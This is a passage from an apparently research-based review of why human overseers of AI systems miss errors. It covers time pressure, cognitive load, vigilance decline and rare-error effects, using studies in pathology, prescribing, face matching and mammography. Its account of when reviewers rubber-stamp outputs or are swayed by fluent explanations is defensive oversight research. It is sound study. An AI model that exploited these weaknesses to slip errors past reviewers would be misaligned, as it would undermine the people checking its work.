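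*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) found a similar advantage with recommendations that came without explanations. Participants screened luggage images for 4.5 or 9 seconds. When the advice came first, the shorter time reduced performance with or without the aid. When the advice came after the participant's own inspection, the shorter time reduced performance only for people working without the aid. But time pressure never improved performance overall, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

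The averages in the puzzle experiment combine people who over-relied on the AI to very different degrees. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants into two equal groups by overreliance rate. People who over-relied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten as well. Under time pressure, both groups did better than people without AI, but only the group that over-relied less did better than the AI alone. This comparison is partly circular, because the groups were defined by how often people followed flawed advice, which itself lowers accuracy. But the pattern held when the researchers grouped people by their overreliance in the first ten minutes and measured accuracy in the last ten.

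Overreliers and other people may benefit from seeing advice at different times. On hard puzzles in the mixture condition, hurried overreliers scored 55% when advice came first and 70% when it came after their own answer. The others were about as accurate either way, and faster when advice came first. This analysis was exploratory. Personality questionnaires did not reliably identify overreliers beforehand, so an organisation that wanted to delay advice only for them would have to observe how people responded to wrong outputs.

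### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2025), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, tested 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician on a task from their own work. More than half of the 28 had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI model's estimate. This estimate came with a visual explanation made up of example cells and coloured dots marking the cells the model had detected. For half of the images in each round, participants had a ten-second countdown. The image blurred when three-quarters of the time had gone, but they could still answer after the countdown ended.

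The researchers relied on a real model's errors instead of planting wrong advice. They trained the model on one collection of images and used it on images from three, so that it made the kinds of errors such models make on unfamiliar material. About half of its results were highly accurate, and the rest included large errors in both directions.

Reliance here is the distance between a participant's two estimates, divided by the sum of that distance and the distance from the second estimate to the AI's figure. If a pathologist first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the pathologist then says 30%, reliance is 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. Mean reliance was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.005, one-tailed). The 2026 reanalysis by Rosbach and colleagues used a two-tailed test and gave almost the same result, 0.48 and 0.54 (p = 0.017).

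This average covers all of the AI's advice, right and wrong, so it doesn't show that hurried pathologists accepted more errors. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) looked at wrong advice separately. It counted the cases in which a pathologist was on the correct side of a 25% tumour-cell threshold, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing, when working alone but moved to the wrong side when given a wrong AI estimate. There were 19 such cases among 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 among 280 without it.

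Time pressure could still have had an effect despite the equal counts, because the difference between them has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, compared with a rate of 7%. The false acceptance rate, meaning the share of wrong advice that participants accepted, must have been higher than 7%, because the 280 estimates include many for which the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong.

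In the cases where wrong advice prevailed, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, though no more frequent. With 19 cases in each condition, the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

The reliance measure may also reflect more than reliance on the AI, because it counts any change between estimates made two weeks apart. A pathologist who ignored the AI but gave a different answer the second time would still score above zero, and time pressure may raise scores by making estimates vary more. However, a regression in the 2026 paper that accounts for the direction of the change also suggests that pathologists relied more on the AI under time pressure. The weight of the AI's figure in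 the final estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the pathologist's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

### Ten or thirty minutes with a language model

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) limited the time for a whole task and let people divide it up as they liked. The 393 participants played city councillors deciding whether to drop lawsuits against a company in return for its proposal to deal with water contamination it had caused. They had seven documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision. A GPT-4o chatbot loaded with the documents was available for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

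The essay score counts valid arguments, references to the documents and assessments of their trustworthiness, and deducts points for fabrications, writing errors and repetition. After writing the essay, participants rated how trustworthy each document was.

| Chatbot access | Essay score, 10 min | Essay score, 30 min | Trustworthiness ratings correct, 10 min | Trustworthiness ratings correct, 30 min |
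|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 28.5% | 37.7% |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 28.3% | 34.0% |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 35.6% | 39.0% |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 35.3% | 44.3% |

People given ten minutes wrote better essays if they had the chatbot from the start, while people given 30 minutes wrote better essays if they began without it. The interaction between time and access was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but most of the individual comparisons were not. In the ten-minute groups, people with access from the start scored significantly higher only than those with late access, and in the 30-minute groups no two groups' essay scores differed significantly.

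When time was sufficient, continuous access to the chatbot impaired judgements of trustworthiness. Participants with the chatbot throughout rated 34.0% of the documents correctly, compared with 44.3% for those without it (p < 0.05), or about 2.4 documents out of seven against 3.1. Zhi and colleagues advise caution because the effect was modest. The scoring also counted unread documents as wrong, so chatbot users may have skipped documents rather than misjudged the ones they read.

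In the experiment, extending the time from 10 to 30 minutes raised essay scores by 3.0 points for people without the chatbot, but by only 1.2 points for those who had it throughout. With the extra time, people who had access from the start also consulted hardly any more documents while writing. A reviewer who begins with the model's account of a case might not use extra time to look at the evidence either. However, the experiment does not measure false acceptance, since nobody had to accept or reject a wrong output, and the researchers found no case in their testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document.

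### When following the aid is the best policy

Hurried people may be right to follow advice more often, because time pressure can make their own work less reliable without making the advice worse. In the second puzzle experiment, people without AI scored 0.66 when unhurried and 0.51 when hurried, while the AI's recommendations were worth 0.70 in both conditions. The pathologists were in a similar position. Working alone, they were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI's help, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2, respectively.

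Time pressure has helped some operators. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they complied with the aid and did as well or better.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found that even hurried people may rely too little on a good system. Their 129 participants saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether they showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, with no explanation, and gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Participants changed their answer on 14.8% of trials after viewing the faces for ten seconds and on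 17.7% after two. Part of that increase was expected, because hurried first answers were less accurate and so disagreed with the system more often. Final accuracy was between 77.6% and 79.8% at every time limit, so participants would have done much better by always accepting the system's verdict.

Always accepting the system's verdict, however, would have let through all of its errors. The policy that gives the most correct answers can therefore have a false acceptance rate of 100%, which defeats the purpose of having an overseer. Hua and colleagues found no reliable increase in acceptance of errors at shorter viewing times (p = 0.29), but with only two errors at each time limit, they had little chance of detecting a difference. On the trials where the system was wrong, its verdict reduced accuracy by 44.4% of its initial level after two seconds' viewing and by 31.1% after ten.

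A quota can produce the same conflict without any lapse by the reviewer. Suppose that three of 60 outputs are wrong, and that each check takes three minutes and catches 90% of errors. With three hours, the reviewer can check everything and will accept 10% of the wrong outputs on average. With one hour, the reviewer can check only 20 outputs. If the reviewer picks them at random and accepts the rest, the false acceptance rate is 1 − (1/3 × 0.9) = 70%. Rejecting the 40 unchecked outputs instead would, on average, discard 38 good ones to stop two bad ones. Unless a missed error is at least 19 times as harmful as a needless rejection, accepting the unchecked outputs is the better choice, and whoever set the quota is responsible for the errors.

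A skilled reviewer would not pick the 20 outputs to check at random, and an explanation could still do harm under a deadline by influencing that choice. If a confident justification makes a wrong output look safe, the reviewer will use the few available checks on other outputs. We can't tell from higher reliance under pressure whether this has happened. An experiment would have to record which outputs hurried reviewers chose to check and compare their choices with the best they could have made in the same time.

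## Cognitive load and divided attention

Cognitive load can impair a reviewer's judgment even without time pressure, because it limits how much attention an output gets. In experiments, people miss more unflagged machine faults when they have other work to do at the same time. There is much less evidence that they follow more wrong advice, and research on persuasion suggests that load could make people more or less likely to accept a wrong output, depending on the explanation.

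People have to divide their attention among everything they are doing, and they can hold only a little information in working memory while they use it. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, put its capacity at about four items when people cannot rehearse them. A reviewer who checks an explanation against a file has to remember the claim while looking for the entry that would confirm it. If a colleague interrupts with a question about another case, the reviewer may find the entry but no longer remember the claim.

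Experimenters impose load by adding a second task, interrupting the first, or making each case harder or longer. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had students respond to some signals and ignore others while they followed a moving target in a driving simulator. Researchers can measure load by asking people how demanding the work felt, recording heart rate or brain activity, or seeing how much worse people do at one task when they have another. Worse performance can mean that the two tasks together are more than a person can manage, or that the person has decided to put less effort into one of them. In the second case, as Rann and Almor point out, one task can improve while the other declines, so an experiment needs to record performance on both.

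Conklin and colleagues propose a measure of cognitive load that needs no body sensors. Their example is a submarine technician who tracks nearby vessels and also reviews an AI system's reasoning about possible cyberattacks. More than 15 tracked vessels, or three manoeuvres in the past hour, would count as high load, and the system would then send the technician fewer low-value alerts. They did not test the measure on any technicians.

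### Monitoring alone and among other tasks

The classic experiments on load and automation come from aviation research. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a simple flight simulation on a PC over four half-hour sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the instruments and dealt with the malfunctions it detected. Participants also had to catch the malfunctions it missed.

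The system detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. When participants had other tasks besides monitoring, those with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at catching its misses after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught the misses very efficiently, and it made no difference which system they had.

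*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a 24-person version of the three-task experiment in more detail. A gauge drifted out of range 16 times in each ten-minute block. The more reliable system dealt with 14 of these malfunctions, leaving two for the participant, and the less reliable one dealt with nine, leaving seven. A green "OK" light stayed on when the system missed a malfunction, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press the right key.

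After the fourth block, people with the variable system caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with a constant system still overlooked many. It made no significant difference whether the constant system missed two malfunctions per block or seven. The researchers had predicted that people would form a view of a consistent system early and then stop revising it. When the automation shut down for the last 20 minutes, the people who had used a constant system improved but still did not catch up with the others.

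These results show that people can monitor a machine very poorly when they have other tasks, but load may not be the only reason. The researchers had told participants to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks, so some of the neglect came from following instructions. The mistakes were also omission errors, in which participants missed problems that the system had failed to flag. Someone who monitors an AI agent's dashboard while answering email could make similar mistakes. By contrast, a reviewer who must accept or reject each output at least has to look at it, and may have an explanation to read.

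*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects both experts and novices and that simple practice cannot overcome it.

### Wrong alerts about safe medicines

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that comes closer to the reviewer's situation, because its participants received wrong advice with a short reason attached. In the experiment, 120 medical students near the end of their degrees each prescribed for nine fictional patients. Every patient's list contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. The software raised an alert about the dangerous medicine for three patients, missed it and raised an alert about a safe one for another three, and raised no alerts for the rest. Each alert named the type of problem and gave specific details.

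The students could check any alert in a drug reference built into the software, and the researchers had told them to trust the reference if the two disagreed. A student who left out the safe medicine because of a false alert made a commission error, which counts as a false acceptance.

The researchers varied load in two ways. Simple scenarios had three medicines and three other facts about the patient, while complex ones had eight medicines and nine other facts. In some of the simple scenarios, a window interrupted the students while they read drug information, and they had to find and remember three facts to calculate a dose.

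| Scenario | Heeded a right alert | Heeded a false alert | Left out the safe medicine with no alert | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 92.5% | 69.2% | 3.3% | 0.94 |
| Simple, interrupted | 91.8% | 59.5% | 6.0% | 1.15 |
| Complex | 90.8% | 64.2% | 12.5% | 0.96 |

The last column applies the standard formula to the first two columns of figures. Neither complexity nor interruption significantly changed commission errors (p = 0.35 and p = 0.08), and the students made fewer of them in both cases. They also didn't become worse at telling correct alerts from false ones. They followed most false alerts even in the simplest scenarios, so people can follow wrong advice without being overloaded.

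The result does not rule out a modest effect of load. The 5-point difference between simple and complex scenarios has a margin of error of about 11 points, so an increase of 5 or 6 points is still possible. The test was also weak in that the extra information barely made the dangerous medicine harder to find. Without alerts, students missed it 45.8% of the time in simple scenarios and 48.3% in complex ones. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites a similar null result from Goddard and colleagues, who gave general practitioners prescribing cases of varying difficulty. Harder cases made the doctors' unaided decisions less accurate but had no effect on commission errors.

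The students did find the complex scenarios more demanding. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera expected high load to cause automation bias when they examined this in a 2018 analysis of the same experiment. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a third analysis, reports that they instead found significantly lower load among students who missed dangerous medicines than among those who caught them. The most likely reason is that checking is demanding. If so, an organisation that asks its reviewers how hard their work feels should not take a low score as good news, because the reviewers may have stopped checking.

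The 2019 analysis also used the software's logs to see how students checked. When an alert was false, they were about as likely to open the reference for that medicine in complex scenarios as in simple ones. However, among students who opened any references, the share of time spent reading them fell from 33.6% in simple scenarios to 19.5% in complex ones. Complex scenarios took about twice as long (a median of 5 minutes 25 seconds, against 2 minutes 45 seconds), so these students read for about a minute in both, even though complex scenarios had eight medicines instead of three.

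In the checking model, load did not change *c* but may have lowered *d*, because each check was shorter. The students' checks were poor to begin with. Even among those who opened the reference that contradicted a false alert, 45.9% heeded the alert, which puts *d* at only about 0.54. At that rate, a student who looked up every alert would still accept nearly half of the false ones. Students who heeded false alerts spent less of their time reading references than those who made no such error (23.6% against 29.7%), but this is a correlation, and more careful students may have read more.

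### Distraction and weak arguments

The alerts in the prescribing experiment were a line or two long. The best evidence on how load affects people who face a longer argument comes from research on persuasion. Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) had students listen to a recorded case for raising their university's tuition fees while noting where an X flashed on a screen. More frequent flashes made the task more distracting. Some students heard arguments that were easy to rebut, and others heard ones that were hard to rebut.

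Distraction made the weak arguments more persuasive and the strong ones less so. Petty and colleagues' explanation was that people respond to their own thoughts about a message as much as to the message itself. Distraction interrupts those thoughts, which are objections when the argument is weak and mostly favourable when it is strong. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, which used a message the students were inclined to welcome.

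Richard Petty and John Cacioppo built this idea into the elaboration likelihood model, where "elaboration" means thinking about the merits of an argument. When people have both the motivation and the ability to elaborate, they take the central route, and their thoughts about the argument decide whether it persuades them. When they lack either, they take the peripheral route and rely on cues that require little thought. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* lists several of these cues, including the source's apparent expertise and the number of arguments, regardless of their quality. It also reports that Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the model's main prediction, that argument quality matters more when people elaborate.

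Chaiken (1980) describes a similar shortcut, in which people accept a message's conclusion without necessarily taking in the arguments for it. A long, orderly explanation from a language model makes such shortcuts easy, because a reviewer can tell at a glance that it sounds expert and gives several reasons.

### The prediction for a fluent but flawed explanation

An argument counts as "weak" in these experiments if it provokes objections in an attentive audience. Researchers usually establish this by trying the arguments out on other people first. A wrong explanation that provokes no objections counts as strong, however false its conclusion, so the experiments don't show that load makes people accept wrong explanations in general.

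Let *e* be the chance that a reviewer reads an explanation closely, *q* the chance of accepting the output after a close reading, and *s* the chance of accepting it after a skim. The chance of acceptance is

*eq* + (1 − *e*)*s*

The formula has the same form as the one for checking, but a person can read closely without checking. If load lowers *e* and does not change *q* or *s*, acceptance rises when *s* is greater than *q* and falls when *s* is less than *q*.

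For illustration, suppose that cognitive load cuts the chance of a close reading from 80% to 40%, and that a reviewer who only skims accepts 70% of outputs, whatever their quality.

| Output and explanation | Accepted after close reading | Accepted under light load | Accepted under heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with a sound explanation | 90% | 86% | 78% |
| Wrong, with a flaw that close reading exposes | 30% | 38% | 54% |
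| Wrong, with no flaw visible in the text | 90% | 86% | 78% |

Cognitive load raises false acceptance by 16 percentage points when close reading would expose the flaw. It also lowers acceptance of right outputs, so the overseer's sensitivity falls from 1.39 to 0.67 while the criterion hardly changes. This loss would be hard to detect from reliance alone, which would rise by only 4 points, from 62% to 66%, if half of the outputs were right and half had flaws of this kind.

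When the text has no visible flaw, load lowers false acceptance by 8 points. GPT-4o's explanation for the failing pupil had no visible flaw, and close reading would only have made the reviewer more confident. With these numbers, load raises false acceptance overall only if close reading exposes flaws in more than a third of the wrong outputs.

The result in the third row depends heavily on how often reviewers accept outputs they only skim. If they accept 95% of these instead of 70%, load raises acceptance in all three rows. Reviewers might accept that many if the system has usually been right or its explanations look authoritative. Reviewers who have learned to distrust the system might accept very few. Conklin and colleagues suggest that an overloaded operator will either ignore the AI's output or rubber-stamp it.

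The prescribing results are compatible with this account. Students could seldom have spotted a false alert just by rereading it, because they needed the drug reference or their own knowledge, so reading the alerts less closely would have made little difference. A direct test would compare reviewers under light and heavy load on longer explanations, some with errors visible in the text and some without.

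### Doubts about the persuasion evidence

One objection concerns "ego depletion", the idea that self-control draws on a limited store that runs down with use. In the original experiment (Baumeister, Bratslavsky et al., 1998), people who had resisted biscuits and chocolates gave up sooner on an unsolvable puzzle. Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann (2007) applied the idea to persuasion and reported that people who had just completed a self-control task were less resistant to weak arguments. If this were right, a morning of careful reviewing could leave people more open to bad explanations in the afternoon, even with nothing to distract them.

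Later attempts to replicate ego depletion have mostly failed. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) coordinated the same experiment in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations across 36 laboratories. Baumeister and Vohs had objected that the task in the 2016 study did not properly require self-control, but Vohs herself led the later study. The theory that self-control draws on a limited store is now a poor basis for predicting how reviewers will behave late in the day.

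These failures do not undermine the distraction experiment. Petty, Wells and Brock distracted people *while* they listened, and their explanation does not depend on a mental resource running out. If competing tasks are the problem, removing them should help immediately, whereas a depleted resource would need time to recover.

A second dispute is whether persuasion has two routes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argued that it has one, in which people weigh a cue, such as the speaker's expertise, as evidence in the same way they weigh an argument. In their view, cues seemed to keep working when people were distracted because experimenters had usually made them shorter and simpler than the arguments. If they are right, the prediction for overseers changes only a little. Load should interfere with whatever is hard to process, whether it supports the output or counts against it. A reviewer under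 load could still notice an obvious contradiction in the explanation, yet overlook a complicated table showing that the system often fails on such cases.

The most serious difficulty is that Petty and colleagues measured attitudes. Whether fees should rise is a matter of opinion, so a student who comes to agree after hearing weak arguments has not made a factual error. A reviewer deciding whether a pupil is failing is judging a fact, and can check it in the marks without finding the flaw in the explanation. Unlike the students, reviewers may also have a good idea of how often the system is wrong and have to answer for their mistakes.

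The students also could not pause the recording to think. A distracted reviewer can reread a written explanation, so distraction may slow the decision without making it worse, provided that the reviewer notices the lapse in attention and any quota leaves time to reread.

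## Long watches for rare errors

Attention can also lapse when a reviewer has only one thing to do. In laboratory experiments, people who watch for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, even when they are rested. Specialists reading breast scans in England did not show this decline, and their work is closer to reviewing AI explanations than watching a radar screen is. For reviewers of that kind, the rarity of errors may be a bigger problem than the length of the session. In nearly all of this research, people looked for signals without an AI recommendation or explanation, so the results concern how well overseers notice errors, not how far an explanation persuades them.

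### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators were failing to notice German submarines. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, describe the test he devised to imitate the radar. A clock hand moved in regular steps, and observers had to report its rare double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, the share of double jumps they detected fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and then more gradually.

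Later experiments on the vigilance decrement have mostly found the same early drop, but as an average over many people. Individuals' results rarely follow the average curve, as Hemmerich and colleagues note, so a manager can't use it to predict when a particular reviewer will start to miss errors.

Mackworth also tried several remedies. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decrement, but that urging people to be attentive had no effect.

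It is less clear what goes wrong during a watch. Observers might become worse at telling double jumps from single ones (lost sensitivity) or less willing to report a double jump when they are unsure (a changed criterion). An overseer whose criterion changed in this way would accept doubtful outputs more readily. Psychologists have disagreed about the explanation since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory found a change of criterion and Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity.

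Observers may also look away or think about something else, and such lapses can look like both a loss of sensitivity and a shift in bias. Suppose an observer reports 90% of signals and wrongly reports 5% of non-signals, then stops paying attention for a fifth of the time. The two rates fall to 72% and 4%. By the standard formulas, sensitivity has dropped from 2.93 to 2.33 and the observer has become more reluctant to report a signal, although they judge what they attend to just as before. In a 2026 experiment cited by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) in *Advances in vigilance research*, McCarley and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities. They found changes in bias, lapses and guessing, but not in sensitivity.

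### Competing explanations and a test with feedback

The most widely held explanation for the decline is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource. The idea resembles ego depletion but rests on different experiments, including some in which harder tasks produced steeper declines. If this explanation is right, rest should restore performance, while rewards and feedback might make people try harder throughout but should not stop the decline.

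Other theories attribute the decline to monotony. The underload theory is that a dull task leaves attention unused, and it drifts to private thoughts. The resource-control theory builds on this idea. It treats mind wandering as the mind's default state, which people prevent through executive control, the ability to keep their thoughts on a goal. In this theory, the amount of attention stays constant during a watch, but control over it weakens. A third theory is that people keep comparing the task with other things they could do or think about, and gradually decide that it is not worth the effort. All of these theories imply that rewards, feedback or a more interesting task could slow the decline without any rest. A break might also help by interrupting the monotony, so the benefit of breaks does not show which kind of theory is right.

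Under the resource-control theory, executive control should also decline alongside vigilance. Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, tested this with data from 589 people who had done a 33-minute attention task. The two declined together, but Hemmerich and colleagues describe the correlation between them as relatively small. In an earlier experiment by Satterfield and colleagues, tiring people's executive control before a watch did not affect their vigilance, which counts against the theory.

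Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, used feedback to test depletion against rival explanations. Their 595 students watched grey characters flash up for 40 milliseconds each, about one a second, and pressed a key when they saw a zero rather than a D or a backward D. One character in six was a zero. Every student had the same ten-second rest after each block of 90 characters. During the rest, half of the students saw their score for the block and the others saw only a countdown.

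Over five blocks (nine minutes), sensitivity fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by only 0.03 with it. In a second experiment, with 99 students and lasting 18 minutes, sensitivity declined in both groups, but much more without feedback (effect size 1.09) than with it (0.40).

In a third experiment, designed to show why feedback worked, feedback had no effect among 281 students at a more selective university. In an unplanned analysis, Robison and colleagues found that feedback helped students with low scores on reasoning tests most and those with the highest scores hardly at all. They suggest that the stronger students were already keeping track of their own performance. This is plausible, but the students in the third experiment also worked in a different setting, and other differences between the universities could explain the lack of effect.

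Depletion alone does not easily explain the first two experiments, because a score on a screen does not replenish anything. Lupiáñez and colleagues also cite recent studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the decline in performance, and they conclude that no single theory accounts for the vigilance decrement. An organisation therefore has some reason to try both breaks and feedback. Feedback is hard to give in AI oversight, however, because often nobody knows which outputs were wrong, except for planted test items or cases whose outcome emerges later.

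### Why people miss rare errors

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even early in a session. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have also found this low-prevalence effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

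The low-prevalence effect is a difference in performance between tasks with common targets and tasks with rare ones, while the vigilance decrement is a difference between the beginning and end of a watch. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* adds that targets in vigilance experiments are fleeting, whereas a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on. Having time to look does not seem to solve the problem, however. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and that forcing people to respond more slowly was among the six that failed.

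Part of the effect may be reasonable, because an overseer should want stronger evidence before rejecting an output when errors are rarer. If the share of wrong outputs falls from one in 20 to one in 200, the evidence should be about ten times as strong.

Inattention seems to play a large part too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 online participants search 1,420 displays for a T among Ls, at their own pace. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially if targets were rare. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, target frequency added little to their predictions of accuracy.

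Dewis and colleagues still doubt that mind wandering is the whole explanation, and their timing data support this doubt. People decided more quickly that a display had no target when targets were rare, but mind wandering made those decisions slower. Some misses presumably happen because people stop searching too soon.

The effect extends to people who label data for AI systems. In one study reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individuals missed more than half of the targets at 10% prevalence, and pooling several people's judgments did not help. Majority voting increases the error rate when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If three people each miss 55% of errors independently, a majority vote misses 57%. If any one of them could reject an output, the group would miss only 17% of errors but would also reject more correct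 outputs.

### More accurate models

An overseer of a more accurate model has fewer errors to find. The reviewer of GPT-4o's exam predictions did not have this problem, because about a third of those predictions were wrong. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, and a reviewer who checks every output catches nine errors in ten. At two minutes per check, the reviewer used to find one error per 22 outputs, or about every 45 minutes, and now finds one per 222, or about every seven and a half hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon which shows that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate.

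A better model can leave fewer errors after review even though its overseer catches a smaller share of them. At the rates Wolfe and colleagues found, searchers would miss 35 targets in 1,000 displays with 500 targets, and three in 1,000 displays with ten. But the number of errors left can rise if the organisation also uses the model for more work. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI brings the agency three times as many applications, and better screening makes it half as likely to err on each one, harmful approvals still rise by half.

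The low-prevalence effect also makes it easy to overestimate how well overseers perform. Experiments on AI advice need many wrong outputs to get usable results. Palod and colleagues, for example, showed participants answers that were wrong half the time. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors in such an experiment may catch a much smaller share at work if only one output in 100 is wrong.

### Breast screening

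Laboratory findings on vigilance have influenced working rules, such as time limits for airport X-ray screeners, so it matters whether the findings hold for professionals at work. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, investigated this in England's breast screening programme, where two specialists examine each woman's mammograms. Both usually read a batch in the same order, so if their vigilance declines, they will be least attentive to the same women. If one read the batch backwards, each could catch cancers the other missed through inattention.

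For each batch, the trial randomly assigned readers to work in the same order or in opposite orders. It covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers, with a median of 35 women per batch. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04).

Individual readers were about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case of a batch as in the first, so the expected decrement did not appear. But the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% by the 40th case.

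A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for a decline to show. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) therefore reanalysed the trial's data, joining batches that a reader had examined with no break of 20 minutes or more between them. The resulting sessions ran to as many as 200 cases, or more than two hours of work for most readers. Again, they found no significant decline in cancer detection. Between the start of a session and the 200th case, the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, because of fewer false alarms, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

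The evidence for these longer sessions is less conclusive than it sounds. Compounded over 100 cases, the study's estimate is a 4% reduction in the odds of finding a cancer, with a confidence interval from an 11% reduction to a 2% increase. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast their study with a Norwegian one of 610,104 women, which found a reduction of about 5% over the first 100 cases, but the two results are compatible. Readers in England could also choose when to stop, so some may have taken a break as soon as they felt their attention slipping. The findings support letting specialists work long sessions if they want to, but don't show that a manager could safely require it.

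Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think readers became more reluctant to recall women but no worse at recognising cancer. The programme recalls about five women for every cancer it finds, so readers could raise their threshold for recall and eliminate mostly false alarms.

Such a shift lowers the detection rate more for an overseer who starts out lenient. Suppose two reviewers have the same sensitivity of 2.5, and both of their criteria move by 0.2 towards acceptance during a shift at work. A strict reviewer who began by catching 97% of wrong outputs would then catch 95%, while a lenient one who began at 60% would catch 52%.

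### Which oversight jobs resemble a radar watch

Reading mammograms differs from Mackworth's test, which had a uniform display and a signal that lasted only a moment. Each mammogram is different and stays on the screen for as long as the reader chooses to look. Hancock, a critic of vigilance research, argues that the vigilance decrement comes from forcing people to keep watch under artificial conditions. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines occur in automated driving and military monitoring, which resemble the laboratory tasks.

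Control over the pace seems to matter. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues, 2018), students looked for 40 critical pairs of letters among 1,200 pairs over 40 minutes. Some compared each pair with a rule held in memory, while others only compared the two letters with each other. Performance declined more steeply on the memory task only when the researchers counted slow responses as errors. A reviewer without a deadline could take that extra time. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 baggage screeners whose performance showed little sign of decline when bags came at a low or medium rate, but did decline at a high rate.

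On this evidence, some forms of AI oversight are much closer to a radar watch than others.

| Overseer's job | Who sets the pace | Can the overseer look again before deciding? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles | The vehicles | Rarely | Clock test |
| Watching an agent's actions as it takes them | The agent | Rarely | Clock test |
| Approving an agent's actions one by one | Mostly the overseer | Yes | Partly breast screening |
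| Reviewing a queue of outputs with explanations | The overseer, unless there is a quota | Yes | Breast screening |

Even the last job differs from breast screening in ways that could matter. Specialists in the English programme read at least 5,000 cases a year and get regular feedback from audits, and most of the evidence they need is in the images. A reviewer has to check an explanation against separate records, so one who speeds up as much as the mammogram readers did might have stopped opening them. Explanations from one model may also resemble each other more than mammograms do, which would make the work more monotonous.

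Work with coding agents can combine several of these jobs. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which studied 36 people programming with an AI agent, describes a lapse in oversight as staying involved but accepting outputs without sufficiently evaluating the substance of the work. A programmer might watch an agent edit code for an hour and then review the finished code. If their attention wandered during that hour, they can still catch the mistakes in the review, provided they read the code itself and not just the agent's summary.

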